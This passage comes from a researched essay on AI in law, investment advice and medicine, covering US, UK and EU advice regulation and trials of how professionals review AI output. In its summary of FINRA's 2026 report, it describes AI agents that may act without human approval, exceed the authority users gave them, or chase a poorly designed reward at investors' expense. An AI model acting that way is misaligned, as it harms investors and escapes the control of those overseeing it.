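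The strongest reply is Eugene Volokh's *Chief Justice Robots* (2019), which argues that people should assess an AI judge by its opinions, not by how it produced them, since nobody can inspect a human judge's thinking either. If expert evaluators found its opinions at least as persuasive as those of human judges, Volokh would accept the AI as a judge.

Experimental evidence supports Volokh on this last point. Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave US federal judges an appeal in a war crimes case, varying whether a precedent favoured the defendant and whether the defendant seemed sympathetic. The defendant's characteristics had a large effect on the judges' decisions, but the precedent had no detectable effect. Yet the judges' written reasons discussed the precedent and did not mention those characteristics. When Posner and Saran (2025) repeated the experiment with OpenAI's GPT-4o, now an old model,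 its decisions followed the precedent and were not affected by how sympathetic the defendant seemed.

A human judge's reasons may not reveal why the judge decided as they did, so the argument from authority cannot depend on their doing so. It can still depend on accountability, because written reasons commit a judge to a public position that another judge can test and overturn. If trial and appeal courts used the same AI model, the appeal would tend to repeat the original mistake. Volokh's test also favours persuasive writing, which language models can produce for either side of many cases. An AI decision is therefore easier to defend in a small contract dispute, where both parties have agreed to it and can appeal to a human judge, than in a criminal trial, where the defendant has no choice and may go to prison.

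## Who is responsible for investment advice that an AI produces?

A registered investment firm is responsible for the advice it gives, even if an algorithm produced the advice and no employee looked at it. Investment advice therefore doesn't need the individual signature that courts require on each filing. Responsibility is harder to assign with general-purpose chatbots, because someone who asks one how to invest their savings may receive advice for which no registered firm is responsible.

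### When information becomes advice

The US Investment Advisers Act of 1940 defines an investment adviser as a person or company in the business of advising others, for pay, on the value of securities (such as shares, bonds and funds) or on whether to buy or sell them. The definition also covers anyone who regularly issues reports on securities for pay. Advisers generally have to register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, or with a state.

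Read literally, this would cover a newspaper's investment column, so the Act excludes publishers of genuine newspapers, magazines and financial publications "of general and regular circulation". The leading case on the exclusion is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Lowe v. SEC* (1985). The SEC revoked the registration of Christopher Lowe's advisory firm after courts convicted him of offences that included taking a client's money. He kept selling newsletters that commented on the market and recommended shares, and the SEC asked the courts to stop him.

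An appeals court sided with the SEC because it thought the Act did not distinguish between personal and impersonal advice. The Supreme Court reversed that decision. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that Congress had mainly wanted to regulate "the business of rendering personalized investment advice", not to license the press. Lowe could publish without registering as long as his newsletters stayed impersonal and were not disguised promotions.

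Suppose a subscriber asks a general-purpose chatbot to summarise a company's accounts. The summary is information, since it would be much the same for any user and takes no position on whether to buy the shares. If the subscriber asks about index funds, which hold all the shares in a market index, the chatbot may reply that they are cheap and well diversified. This reply favours one kind of investment, but it is impersonal in the sense that mattered in *Lowe*, and newspapers print the same view every week.

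The subscriber then mentions being 58, having $80,000 in savings and planning to retire at 65. The chatbot suggests putting 60% in a named share fund and 40% in a named bond fund. This is personalised advice, even with a disclaimer below it. The developer could still argue that it is not in the business of giving such advice, or that nobody pays it to. SEC staff have long interpreted "compensation" broadly, so a monthly subscription might count, but compensation would be harder to show for a free chatbot.

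Unlike a newsletter, a chatbot conversation can turn into personal advice partway through, as soon as the user adds an age and a sum of money. For *AI Financial Advice* (2026), Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues had 952 US adults write their own requests for financial advice and put them to OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Fewer than 3% of the respondents named a specific investment by its market symbol, but 7% of the model's answers recommended Vanguard products.

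The SEC has not settled how the Act applies to such answers. In February 2026 Brian Daly, director of its Division of Investment Management, acknowledged open questions about whether AI tools could count as investment advice or require registration, according to Vigilant's *SEC Director of IM Discusses AI in Investment Management* (2026).

### The duties of advisers and brokers

In a 2019 interpretation, the SEC explained that an adviser's fiduciary duty consists of a duty of care and a duty of loyalty. The duty of care requires an adviser to make a reasonable inquiry into the client's finances and goals, give advice in the client's best interest, and monitor the investments over the course of the relationship. Under the duty of loyalty, an adviser must not put its own interests ahead of the client's, and must disclose conflicts of interest fully enough for the client to give informed consent.

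Brokers, who carry out trades for customers, follow a separate rule, Regulation Best Interest, in force since June 2020. A broker that recommends an investment to a retail customer must act in the customer's best interest at the time of the recommendation, but generally has no duty to monitor the investment afterwards. If a broker's AI tool suggests a fund that becomes unsuitable two years later, the broker has probably not broken the rule, though an adviser that manages the same customer's account probably should have noticed the change.

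Neither set of duties depends on who or what produced the advice. Troutman Pepper Locke's *AI heightens old compliance risks for investment advisers* notes that an adviser's obligations under the Act stay the same when it uses AI.

### Robo-advisers

Automated advisers, or robo-advisers, have used algorithms to make portfolio decisions since around 2010. A customer fills in a short online questionnaire about age, goals and willingness to take risk. The software assigns the customer a ready-made portfolio, buys the funds and later trades to keep the proportions on target. This is the top step in the ladder of roles, where a system decides and acts. The firm that runs the software registers as the adviser and owes the fiduciary duty.

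In June 2022 the SEC brought a case against three Charles Schwab companies over their robo-adviser. Schwab had told clients that a disciplined method determined how much of each portfolio to hold in cash. The SEC found that Schwab had set the cash levels in advance according to how much money it wanted to make. Schwab moved the cash to its own bank, lent it out and kept the difference between the interest it earned and the interest it paid clients. Its own analysis showed that clients would earn less under most market conditions while taking the same risk. Schwab paid $187 million to settle, without admitting or denying the findings.

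Holding 10% of a $50,000 portfolio in cash would cost a client about $250 in a year when other investments earned five percentage points more than cash. Few clients would notice that. Testing the software's accuracy would not have revealed the problem either, because the software worked as Schwab intended and the problem was one of loyalty to clients. The SEC could hold the firm responsible without finding an employee who had approved each portfolio, because the firm had chosen the rule and profited from it.

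One of the SEC's first robo-adviser cases, in 2018, was against Wealthfront, which told clients that it monitored their accounts for "wash sales" but did not. In a wash sale, an investor sells at a loss but buys the same investment back so soon that the loss brings no immediate tax benefit. Wash sales occurred in at least 31% of the accounts enrolled in Wealthfront's tax strategy, and the firm paid $250,000.

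### US oversight of newer AI

In 2023 the SEC proposed a stricter rule for conflicts like Schwab's. Firms that used predictive analytics to guide investors would have had to eliminate or neutralise any conflict that put the firm's interests first, not just disclose it. Critics objected that the proposal defined the technology so broadly that it could cover a spreadsheet. The SEC withdrew it in June 2025, along with several other proposals, so disclosure and consent remain the main protection. That protection is weak when customers rarely read the documents, though the Schwab case shows that the SEC can still act when a firm conceals the conflict.

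Since then the SEC has relied on speeches and inspections. Simpson Thacher's *Daly discusses the future of e-delivery* (2026) reports that Daly also used the February speech to invite firms to ask for no-action letters, in which SEC staff say they will not recommend enforcement against a planned product. By October, Daly was telling advisers not to wait for guidance on AI, according to The Professions Cloud's *The SEC Says Don't Wait for AI Guidance* (2026).

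The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers under the SEC, discusses their use of generative AI in *GenAI*, part of its 2026 oversight report. Brokers most often use generative AI to summarise documents and extract information from them. FINRA's existing rules apply, including the one that requires a supervisory system suited to the firm's business. FINRA also suggests that firms log prompts and answers, record which model version they used and when, and have people check the output regularly.

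The report is more cautious about AI agents, warning that they may act without a person checking and approving their actions, exceed the authority a user meant to give them, or take so many steps that nobody can reconstruct why they acted. A poorly designed reward could also lead an agent to pursue results that harm investors. FINRA suggests that firms consider where to require human oversight and how to restrict what agents can do, but it does not require a person to approve each action.

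Daly has gone further, at least for proxy voting, in which advisers vote on company matters for the investors whose shares they manage. He said in January 2026 that AI which can carry out its own recommendations should not replace human judgment (Bloomberg Law, *SEC Official Says Investment Advisors Can Use AI for Proxy Votes*, 2026). That is hard to reconcile with robo-advisers, which already trade without anyone approving each order. In Law360's *Dem Lawmakers Probe SEC On Brokerage AI Agents*, Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee ask the SEC to explain its view of agents that trade for customers of retail brokers, including what their developers should be responsible for.

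### The UK and the EU

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) can penalise individuals as well as firms. Under its Senior Managers Regime, if a firm breaks the rules, the executive in charge of that area can be penalised for not taking reasonable steps to prevent it. This restores some of the personal deterrence that is lost when only the firm is penalised. In November, the FCA reminded firms that the business and its senior managers remain responsible for meeting their obligations when they use AI agents, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026).

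The regime will be harder to apply as systems become more independent. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a study for the FCA's board, finds that accountability becomes harder to trace when models change over time and firms depend on outside developers. For example, an executive can take reasonable steps to test a model in March, but the supplier may have replaced it by June.

The UK also divides financial help into more kinds than the US does, mainly because few people pay for full advice. According to Mills, 9% of consumers use traditional advice. Under the targeted support regime, whose rules the FCA published in December 2025, an authorised firm can suggest a product to a group of customers with similar circumstances, without assessing each person in full. In December 2026 the FCA finalised rules that make it easier to give advice on a single decision about pensions or savings. These rules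 take effect on 2 June 2027 (Wraight, 2026, *FCA finalises rules letting firms give narrower advice on single money decisions*).

| Type of help | What a customer with £30,000 in cash might hear |
|---|---|
| Guidance | Shares have usually earned more than cash over long periods, but they can fall |
| Targeted support | People with a lot of cash and no costly debts could consider this fund |
| Limited-scope advice | You should put £15,000 of your savings into this fund |
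| Full advice | A plan that also covers your pension, tax, debts and family |

Targeted support, in which a firm fits a suggestion to a type of person, is an obvious use for AI because much financial software already sorts customers into groups. *Lowe*'s distinction between personal and impersonal advice leaves out this middle category. The FCA treats it as a regulated service, so the firm remains responsible for defining the groups sensibly.

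General-purpose chatbots are outside this system. *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?* (Fatchett, 2026) reports the FCA's published position that their users are not receiving regulated advice. Fatchett, a lawyer, disputes this, and the wording of UK law gives him some support. For most authorised firms, only a personal recommendation counts as regulated investment advice. For a company without authorisation, the definition is wider and can include an opinion on the merits of buying a particular investment. A chatbot that advised a user to split savings between shares and bonds might fall outside this wider definition, but naming a fund would bring it much closer. A court would still have to decide whether the developer is the one giving the advice.

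In July 2026, Scottish Legal News reported that Mills had recommended that the FCA consider within three to six months whether to bring general-purpose models into regulation (*FCA weighs AI regulation as review warns of risks to financial consumers*). In October, the FCA urged AI companies to make the limits of their chatbots' financial guidance clearer (EconoTimes, *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits*, 2026). In its November guidance, the FCA warned technology companies that some agents may need authorisation at launch and that others may come to need it as they develop. Albu reports that the FCA is most concerned about agents that move money, arrange loans or make investment decisions at speed (*FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, 2026).

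EU law is clearer about firms' responsibility but leaves much the same gap for public chatbots. It defines investment advice as a personal recommendation, and a firm that gives one through an automated system remains fully responsible for checking that it suits the client. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national regulators, said in 2024 that a firm's management body is responsible for the firm's decisions whether people or AI tools make them. ESMA also warned firms about staff who use public chatbots without approval. In 2025 it warned investors that public AI tools are not authorised to give investment advice and have no duty to act in the user's interest.

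### How good is the advice?

Many people already rely on this advice. In Choukhmane and colleagues' survey, 48% of respondents had used AI for financial advice or information in the previous three months. The respondents came from an online panel, whose members probably use AI more than most people. Mills reports that about 26% of people in the UK trust general-purpose chatbots for financial advice, and one in five are open to letting AI make decisions for them. Figures for professionals are scarcer, but *5 AI-related steps to take before the SEC examiner knocks* (Shaw, 2026) reports that firms use AI more than ever while few have clear policies on human oversight.

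On average the advice seems sound. Choukhmane and colleagues simulated 1,000 people who followed GPT-5.2's advice every year from age 22. Nearly all invested in diversified share funds and had more than $10,000 by age 30, which is better than many of the survey's respondents had managed. But the model often relied on round numbers and fixed rules, and it told people who lost their jobs to cut spending sharply even when they had enough savings to avoid it. It also recommended more shares when a request included the words "I am a man" than when the same request came from a woman.

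King's College London's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* (2026) is less favourable. Most of the models tested recommended safer portfolios than professional advisers did, which could cost an investor up to £42,000 over 20 years for every £100,000 invested. This is compatible with the result from Choukhmane and colleagues, who compared AI mainly with what people do on their own, while the King's researchers compared it with professionals. The professionals' fees also erased much of their advantage.

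It is less clear that the advice fits the client, as the duty of care requires. Ross and Lo (2026), in *One Size Fits None*, asked four OpenAI models to build portfolios for 1,000 invented clients from a menu of 20 products. They then trained simpler statistical models to predict the recommendations from the clients' details. For most of the OpenAI models, the client's stated risk tolerance carried 57% to 88% of the predictive weight, and income hardly mattered. For GPT-5.4, the strongest model tested, the weight was spread more evenly, so some of this problem may disappear as models improve. Another study, *One Advisor for the Whole World?*, posed the same problem in 21 countries and found nearly uniform advice, although the models' explanations mentioned local conditions.

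Heavy reliance on one answer about risk matters more because people often change their answer. *Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) used a US survey that asked the same households about risk in 2007 and again in 2009, and 41% chose a different answer the second time. The researchers gave seven recent models the details of 800 households twice, changing only that answer. The recommended share of stocks moved by 24 to 35 percentage points on average, depending on the model. Asking the identical question twice moved it by only 0.6 to 4.2 points.

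Some of that movement is right, since people's attitudes do change, and the financial crisis fell between the two surveys. To estimate how much is justified, Bakshi and colleagues treat each answer as a mixture of the client's true attitude and random error. An adviser should then start from the attitude that the client's age, wealth and other facts predict, and move only part of the way towards the stated answer:

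estimated attitude = predicted attitude + λ × (stated answer − predicted attitude)

The fraction λ is (0.47 − 0.21) / (1 − 0.21), or about 0.33, where 0.47 is the correlation between a household's two answers and 0.21 is the share of the variation in answers explained by the other facts. If the facts predict level 2 on the four-level scale and the client answers 3, the best estimate is 2.33. By this standard, the swings in advice were 2.4 to 3.3 times too large. The calculation assumes that a model told the answer is very reliable gives the same advice as it would if the client's attitude were known for certain.

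In one experiment, telling the models that they must act in the client's best interest hardly changed the swings, so a firm can't meet its fiduciary duty by writing it into the prompt. A clarifying question, which a careful human adviser would ask anyway, worked much better. In a scripted test, the average swing fell from 33.5 points to 1.9 when the client was asked to confirm an answer and corrected it.

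Human advisers have their own faults, including high fees and conflicts of interest, and they may tailor their advice too little. Bakshi and colleagues cite earlier work in which advisers often gave similar portfolios to quite different clients. Talking with a chatbot doesn't guarantee better-tailored advice either. In *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (2025), chatbots built on models that are now old came close to a human expert at finding out what two kinds of investor wanted, but were 40.5% less accurate with a risk-taking investor.

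### Why does finance accept automated decisions?

Robo-advisers have operated in the US for more than a decade on terms under which no US firm could have run an automated doctor or judge. People usually explain this by saying that financial losses are reversible, that results are measurable, or that the law licenses companies.

Compensation can make up for a bad investment more fully than for a wrong operation, because the investor's loss is itself money. This partly explains why medicine is stricter, but it doesn't explain the treatment of lawyers, since many lawsuits are only about money. Financial losses are also reversible only if someone can pay. In 2012 a software fault at the trading firm Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders to the market in 45 minutes. The firm lost more than $460 million and needed a rescue. A 64-year-old who loses a third of their savings to unsuitable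 advice may wait years for compensation, or get none if no firm owes it.

An investor can see the value of a portfolio every day, but not whether the advice behind it was good, which weakens the argument from measurable results. Suppose an AI adviser's clients earn 1% a year less than they would with a better adviser, and this gap varies randomly from year to year with a standard deviation of about 5%. To detect the shortfall at the usual threshold of two standard errors, the standard error must fall to 0.5%, which takes 100 years of results (5% / √100 = 0.5%). Adding more clients helps little if they hold similar portfolios.

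The same problem affects claims that AI can beat the market. *Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (2026) found that language models could beat it, but not robustly when they ran on their own, because errors in finding data or calculating went straight into the investment decisions. Regulators can much more quickly measure fees, trading errors and whether a firm followed its stated method. The cases against Schwab and Wealthfront concerned that kind of failure.

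Corporate licensing is the best of the three explanations. The SEC registers firms, so a company can owe the duty and pay the penalty without a person deciding each case. By contrast, many US states restrict companies from practising medicine, and most do not let non-lawyers own law firms. But the SEC does not test a firm's competence when registering it, or certify that its algorithm gives good advice. Corporate licensing is also a choice that legislators could make in other fields, as England has begun to do by authorising an AI-based law firm.

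Robo-advisers were also easier to accept because their task was narrow. Most choose among a few diversified portfolios, using a rule that the firm wrote and an examiner can read. A language model can recommend almost any investment, for reasons that nobody wrote down. To find out how it weighs a client's age against their appetite for risk, an examiner would have to test it on hundreds of invented or anonymised clients, as Ross and Lo did and as Bakshi and colleagues did. The examiner would have to repeat the test whenever the developer changed the model.

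## Do professionals catch the AI's mistakes when they review its work?

Professionals who review an AI system's work catch some of its mistakes, miss many others, and reject some answers that were right. Whether their review reduces errors overall depends heavily on how often the AI is wrong. When the AI is rarely wrong, a reviewer of ordinary skill can easily make its output worse.

Most rules in medicine, law and investment rest on the hopeful assumption that a human reviewer makes the AI's output safe. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act states this assumption most fully. It requires high-risk systems to be open to effective human oversight, to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. Article 14 mentions automation bias only as a tendency that overseers should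 stay aware of, and it does not specify what share of errors they have to catch. The FDA's independent-review criterion rests on the same assumption.

### The arithmetic of review

Let e be the share of cases in which the AI is wrong, c the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects, and o the share of correct outputs that the reviewer overturns and replaces with something wrong. Review removes e × c errors and adds (1 − e) × o, so it helps only when

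e × c > (1 − e) × o

If an AI errs in 8 cases out of 100 and the reviewer corrects half of those errors, 4 remain. But if the reviewer also overturns 5% of the 92 correct outputs, that adds 4.6 new errors, for a total of 8.6, compared with 8 without the review.

| AI errors per 100 cases | Errors per 100 after review (c = 50%, o = 5%) | Highest o at which review still helps (c = 50%) |
|---|---|---|
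| 20 | 14.0 | 12.5% |
| 8 | 8.6 | 4.3% |
| 2 | 5.9 | 1.0% |
| 0.5 | 5.2 | 0.25% |

The reviewer is equally skilled in every row, but review cuts a weak model's errors from 20 to 14 and raises a strong model's from 2 to 5.9. In practice, c and o would also change with the model. A reviewer who learns that a model is rarely wrong will probably overturn fewer of its answers, but may also read them less closely, and a strong model's remaining errors may be harder to spot.

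The inequality gives every error the same weight, though some errors do more harm than others. If the 4 errors that the reviewer removes would each have caused a serious injury, and the 4.6 new ones each lead to a repeat blood test, the review is well worth having. A hospital would need to weight errors by harm before basing a decision on these figures.

### The trials of 2024

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) first made researchers doubt the value of review. In the trial, 50 physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual resources, and they scored 76% for diagnostic reasoning, against 74% for the rest, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points more than the physicians who did not have it. A later trial by the same group, summarised in *AI Consilium*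 (2026), tested how physicians would manage a patient's care instead of how they would diagnose it. GPT-4 raised their scores, but they took longer.

Also in 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments on people working with AI, in medicine and elsewhere. Where people were better than the AI at a task, the combination did better than either alone. Where the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's alone, according to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026). The combination could still beat the person alone. The inequality predicts this pattern, because a better AI leaves fewer errors for a person to correct and more correct answers to spoil.

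Both results concern old models. Newer models make fewer errors, but nothing suggests that doctors have become correspondingly better at finding them.

### Trials that give doctors wrong advice

A trial that uses an AI's ordinary output may contain too few errors to measure how many a reviewer catches, so some researchers plant errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews an early example, in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms. The radiologists saw suggested ratings they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

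Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the AI's suggestion was right, but only 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%, so even they gave an incorrect rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. Using these figures in the inequality with a 30% AI error rate, the very experienced group would remove 13.7 errors per 100 cases and add 12.4, a slight net benefit. The inexperienced group would remove 5.9 and add 14.2.

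Language models give reasons as well as a rating, and training in AI might help doctors question their output. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested 44 physicians in Pakistan between June and August 2025, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each physician had six written cases and could consult or ignore GPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

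The physicians with error-free advice scored 84.9% and those with flawed advice 73.3%, a gap of 14 percentage points after adjustment. Only half of the recommendations in the flawed-advice group contained errors, so the loss on those cases was probably about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of participants consulted GPT-4o, so the effect on those who read the bad advice may have been larger still. The trial had no group working without AI, so it doesn't show whether doctors with a partly unreliable assistant do worse than doctors with none. Also, no current model is wrong in half of such cases. Still, the result suggests that a training course may not solve the problem.

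People also seem more likely to follow an AI when its output is harder to verify independently, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. This is a problem for a rule that relies on review, because a professional would most need the AI's help with the cases that are hardest to check.

### A test with real patients in Kenya

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, where clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma, see many of the patients. Its first decision support system used fixed rules. According to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), those rules improved adherence to national guidelines but covered only some common conditions. Penda later introduced AI Consult, a language model tool that reads what the officer enters in the patient's record and alerts the officer if something looks wrong. The AI reviews the human's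 work, which is the reverse of the usual arrangement, and the human decides whether to accept the correction.

A 2025 study of nearly 40,000 visits to 15 of the clinics found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with AI Consult, according to Devex's *Africa's AI health moment is here. The evidence says proceed carefully*. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) then ran a randomised trial to test whether patients recovered better, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool, which ran on GPT-4o, and followed 9,347 patients for 14 days.

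Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the group without AI. After adjustment for the clinic and the officer, the estimate slightly favoured the AI group, but the difference could still be due to chance. The officers with AI wrote better notes, and experts more often judged their diagnoses and treatment plans appropriate. Treatment failed for so few patients in either group that the trial could have missed a modest benefit.

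An expert panel examined 1,000 of the tool's most serious alerts from the trial and rated 92% of them as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. The officers followed the advice in full in only 195 cases, followed part of it in 573 and ignored it in 232. The panel considered their response unjustified in 716 cases. In most of those cases the officers must have rejected at least part of the advice, since they followed it in full only 195 times.

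The Kenyan officers therefore made the opposite mistake from the doctors in Pakistan, ignoring good warnings rather than accepting bad advice. A tired or busy person may do the first at work and the second in an experiment, and keeping a "human in the loop" does not fix either. The tool did not noticeably lengthen visits, but the median visit in both groups was 11 minutes, which leaves little time to reconsider a plan.

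*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial of a chatbot that prepares patients for a specialist appointment. The trial looked for signs that doctors had copied the chatbot's assessments, and found that their notes could not be told apart from those of doctors who had not received any. This suggests that the doctors did not copy the assessments, but it could also mean that the assessments had little influence, good or bad.

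### Lawyers and financial analysts

Trials in law have mostly used students, who have less experience to draw on than practising lawyers when they check an answer. Michigan Law (2025) describes a trial in which 127 students each completed six tasks, such as drafting a contract or a client email. They did two without AI, two with OpenAI's o1-preview and two with Vincent AI, a tool that ties its answers to legal sources. After the students' own review, the work they handed in contained 11 hallucinations with o1-preview, 3 with Vincent and 4 without AI, according to the researchers' figures, which Vincent's maker, vLex, quotes in *Ready for Primetime*. Each condition covered about 250 assignments, so the counts are low and the difference between 3 and 4 is not meaningful. But the students let through clearly more errors with o1-preview, which had no sources attached.

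A trial at the University of Minnesota, published in April 2026, tested whether people who use AI early in a task still understand the law well enough to judge a later answer. According to Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, Bednar, Cleveland, Erbsen and Schwarcz gave about 100 law students a problem on an obscure point of property law. The students first had 75 minutes to combine five sources into a memo on the legal rule. One group used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for the memo and the other worked without AI. Both groups then answered questions and applied the rule to a client's case without AI.

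The AI group wrote better first memos in less time, understood the rule no worse, and did better when applying it unaided, although the researchers had expected the group to understand less. Schwarcz said that AI had helped these students form a stronger grasp of the legal framework (Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning*). In the last stage, both groups had 20 minutes to revise their second memo with Gemini, and in many cases the memo got slightly worse. AI also tended to bring students closer to the average, improving the weakest work and sometimes harming the best. The study covered one afternoon's work on one topic, so it didn't test how relying on AI for years affects a lawyer.

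As in medicine, reviewers may now find it hard to improve on the AI's own answers. In June, Stanford University (2026) reported a blind comparison in which law professors wrote 40 contract law questions that students might ask, then rated answers from AI and from each other. The AI systems performed about as well as the best human instructor. *How AI Can Significantly Improve Legal Work*, an Insurance Thought Leadership article by a co-author of the Michigan and Minnesota trial, reports that checking and correcting AI work has often been slower than doing the work directly, particularly for highly skilled lawyers.

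Comparable trials with financial analysts are much scarcer. *From Man vs. Machine to Man + Machine* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) compared analysts' forecasts of share prices with those of an AI model built before today's language models. The AI beat most analysts, but forecasts that combined the two had fewer extreme errors. This shows that analysts had useful knowledge the model lacked, but because a formula combined the forecasts, it doesn't show that analysts who could see the model's forecast would know when to overrule it. Researchers could test that without waiting years for investments to succeed or fail by planting factual mistakes in the AI's work, such as a misread cash-flow figure, that analysts can check against the accounts.

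### Does using AI erode the skill needed to check it?

Reviewers may get worse at catching errors if the AI does most of the work, which would lower c over time. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths that could become cancer. AI can mark suspected growths on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. In examinations done without AI, the doctors found at least one of these growths in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the system arrived and in 22.4% in the three months after.

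The comparison was not randomised, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The detection rate with AI switched on was 25.3%, also lower than the doctors' rate before they had AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that exposure to AI had lowered the standard by which people now judge it. But one would also expect a fall in both groups if the later patients had fewer growths or the doctors had less time for each.

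*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) is a study, planned in advance, that followed the same 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. It found no significant loss of skill. Inexperienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm in 31.9% of patients before AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% after its removal. After adjustment for the type of patient, the rates before AI and after its removal were no different. The rate for experienced doctors stayed between 27% and 28% throughout.

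The Norwegian study is the better evidence, although it is small and used a different AI system and a different measure. Its results for experienced doctors are hard to reconcile with a loss as large as the one in the Polish study, but they don't rule out a smaller one. Neither study followed doctors who had trained with AI from the start. Those doctors might never acquire the skill, and a before-and-after comparison could not detect that.

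### Changing how the AI presents its evidence

If professionals review poorly because of what they see on the screen, changing what it shows might help, but adding explanations has a poor record. In a study by Jabbour and colleagues that *AI Consilium* summarises, systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and images showing what the AI had relied on did not remove the effect.

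Linked sources should make an AI's answer easier to check. Chanda and colleagues tested them with CORA, an assistant that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites what it finds. CORA ran on Llama-4 Scout, which was well behind the best models. Forty-six physicians answered dermatology questions alone, then saw CORA's answers with citations, judged whether the citations supported them, and could change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

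Physicians were more willing to accept CORA's advice, right or wrong, when a citation seemed to support it. When CORA was right and the physician had been wrong, the physician switched in 77% of cases with apparent support and 34% without it. When CORA was wrong and the physician had been right, the physician kept the correct answer in only 8 of 23 cases with apparent support, compared with 23 of 25 without it. This second comparison covers only 48 cases. The physicians also judged for themselves whether a citation supported CORA, so the errors that seemed well supported may have been harder to recognise anyway.

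The same counts give the values for the inequality. CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%. The physicians ended up with the right answer in 31 of the 92 cases where CORA was wrong (c = 34%), and with a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 where it was right (o = 10%). They did much better with CORA than without it, but they still made 17.4 errors per 100 decisions, while CORA alone would have made 12.5.

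A doctor who commits to an answer before seeing the AI's should be less easily swayed by it. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, with 70 US physicians and a specially instructed version of GPT-4. In one group the AI gave its opinion first, and in the other the physician did. The AI then set out where the two agreed and disagreed and commented on each diagnosis. Physicians scored 75% with conventional resources, 82% when they went first and 85% when the AI did. The AI alone scored 87%. The differences between 82%, 85% and 87% could be due to chance.

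Physicians who assessed the case before seeing the AI's view scored 8.9 points lower on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, than those who saw the AI's view first. Among participants who followed the instructions, those who went first also took 92 seconds longer per case, or about half an hour over a day of 20 patients. The trial did not plant errors in the AI's advice, so it measured the drawbacks of going first when the advice is good, but not how much going first protects against bad advice.

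The physician's answer also influenced the AI's. When the physician went first, the AI's supposedly independent list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of a sample of cases, compared with 3% when the AI went first. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) found the same weakness in simulations that gave models either expert or deliberately misleading context. A hospital that wants two independent opinions should have the software record its answer before it receives the doctor's.

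Telling doctors how far to trust each answer has been the most direct success so far against planted errors. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training worked through six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained serious errors in three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a red, amber or green light and a confidence score supplied by three models from different developers. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the others.

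The true effect could be as small as 1.4 points or as large as 13.9, and the trial can't separate the effect of the benchmark figure from that of the lights. Using planted errors may also make the method look better than it is. The other three models were unlikely to share a mistake that a researcher had inserted, but they might well share one that a model made naturally, and the light would then be green.

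Everett and colleagues' software listed the evidence for and against each diagnosis. When physicians answered first and then saw this display, their scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. Because every physician with AI saw the same display, the trial can't show how much the contrary evidence contributed. Listing it is still sensible, since a doctor who sees only supporting evidence has to think of the objections without prompting.

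An AI can also organise the evidence without recommending a decision. The first stage of the Minnesota trial came close to this. Gemini helped students set out the legal rule, and they then decided unaided how it applied to the client. They did better than students who had worked without AI throughout, and took no longer. But no group received a recommended answer to the client's problem, so the trial doesn't show that withholding one is better than giving it. An AI that makes no recommendation can still mislead by what it leaves out, as in the example of the missing blood test.

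### Should organisations redesign review or drop it?

The evidence supports two quite different conclusions, the first being that review fails because organisations set it up badly. Physicians with ordinary access to GPT-4 in 2024 gained almost nothing from it, while those with Everett and colleagues' structured version, which used a model of the same generation, gained 7 to 10 points on the same cases. Coloured lights also helped doctors notice errors that a 20-hour course had not taught them to find.

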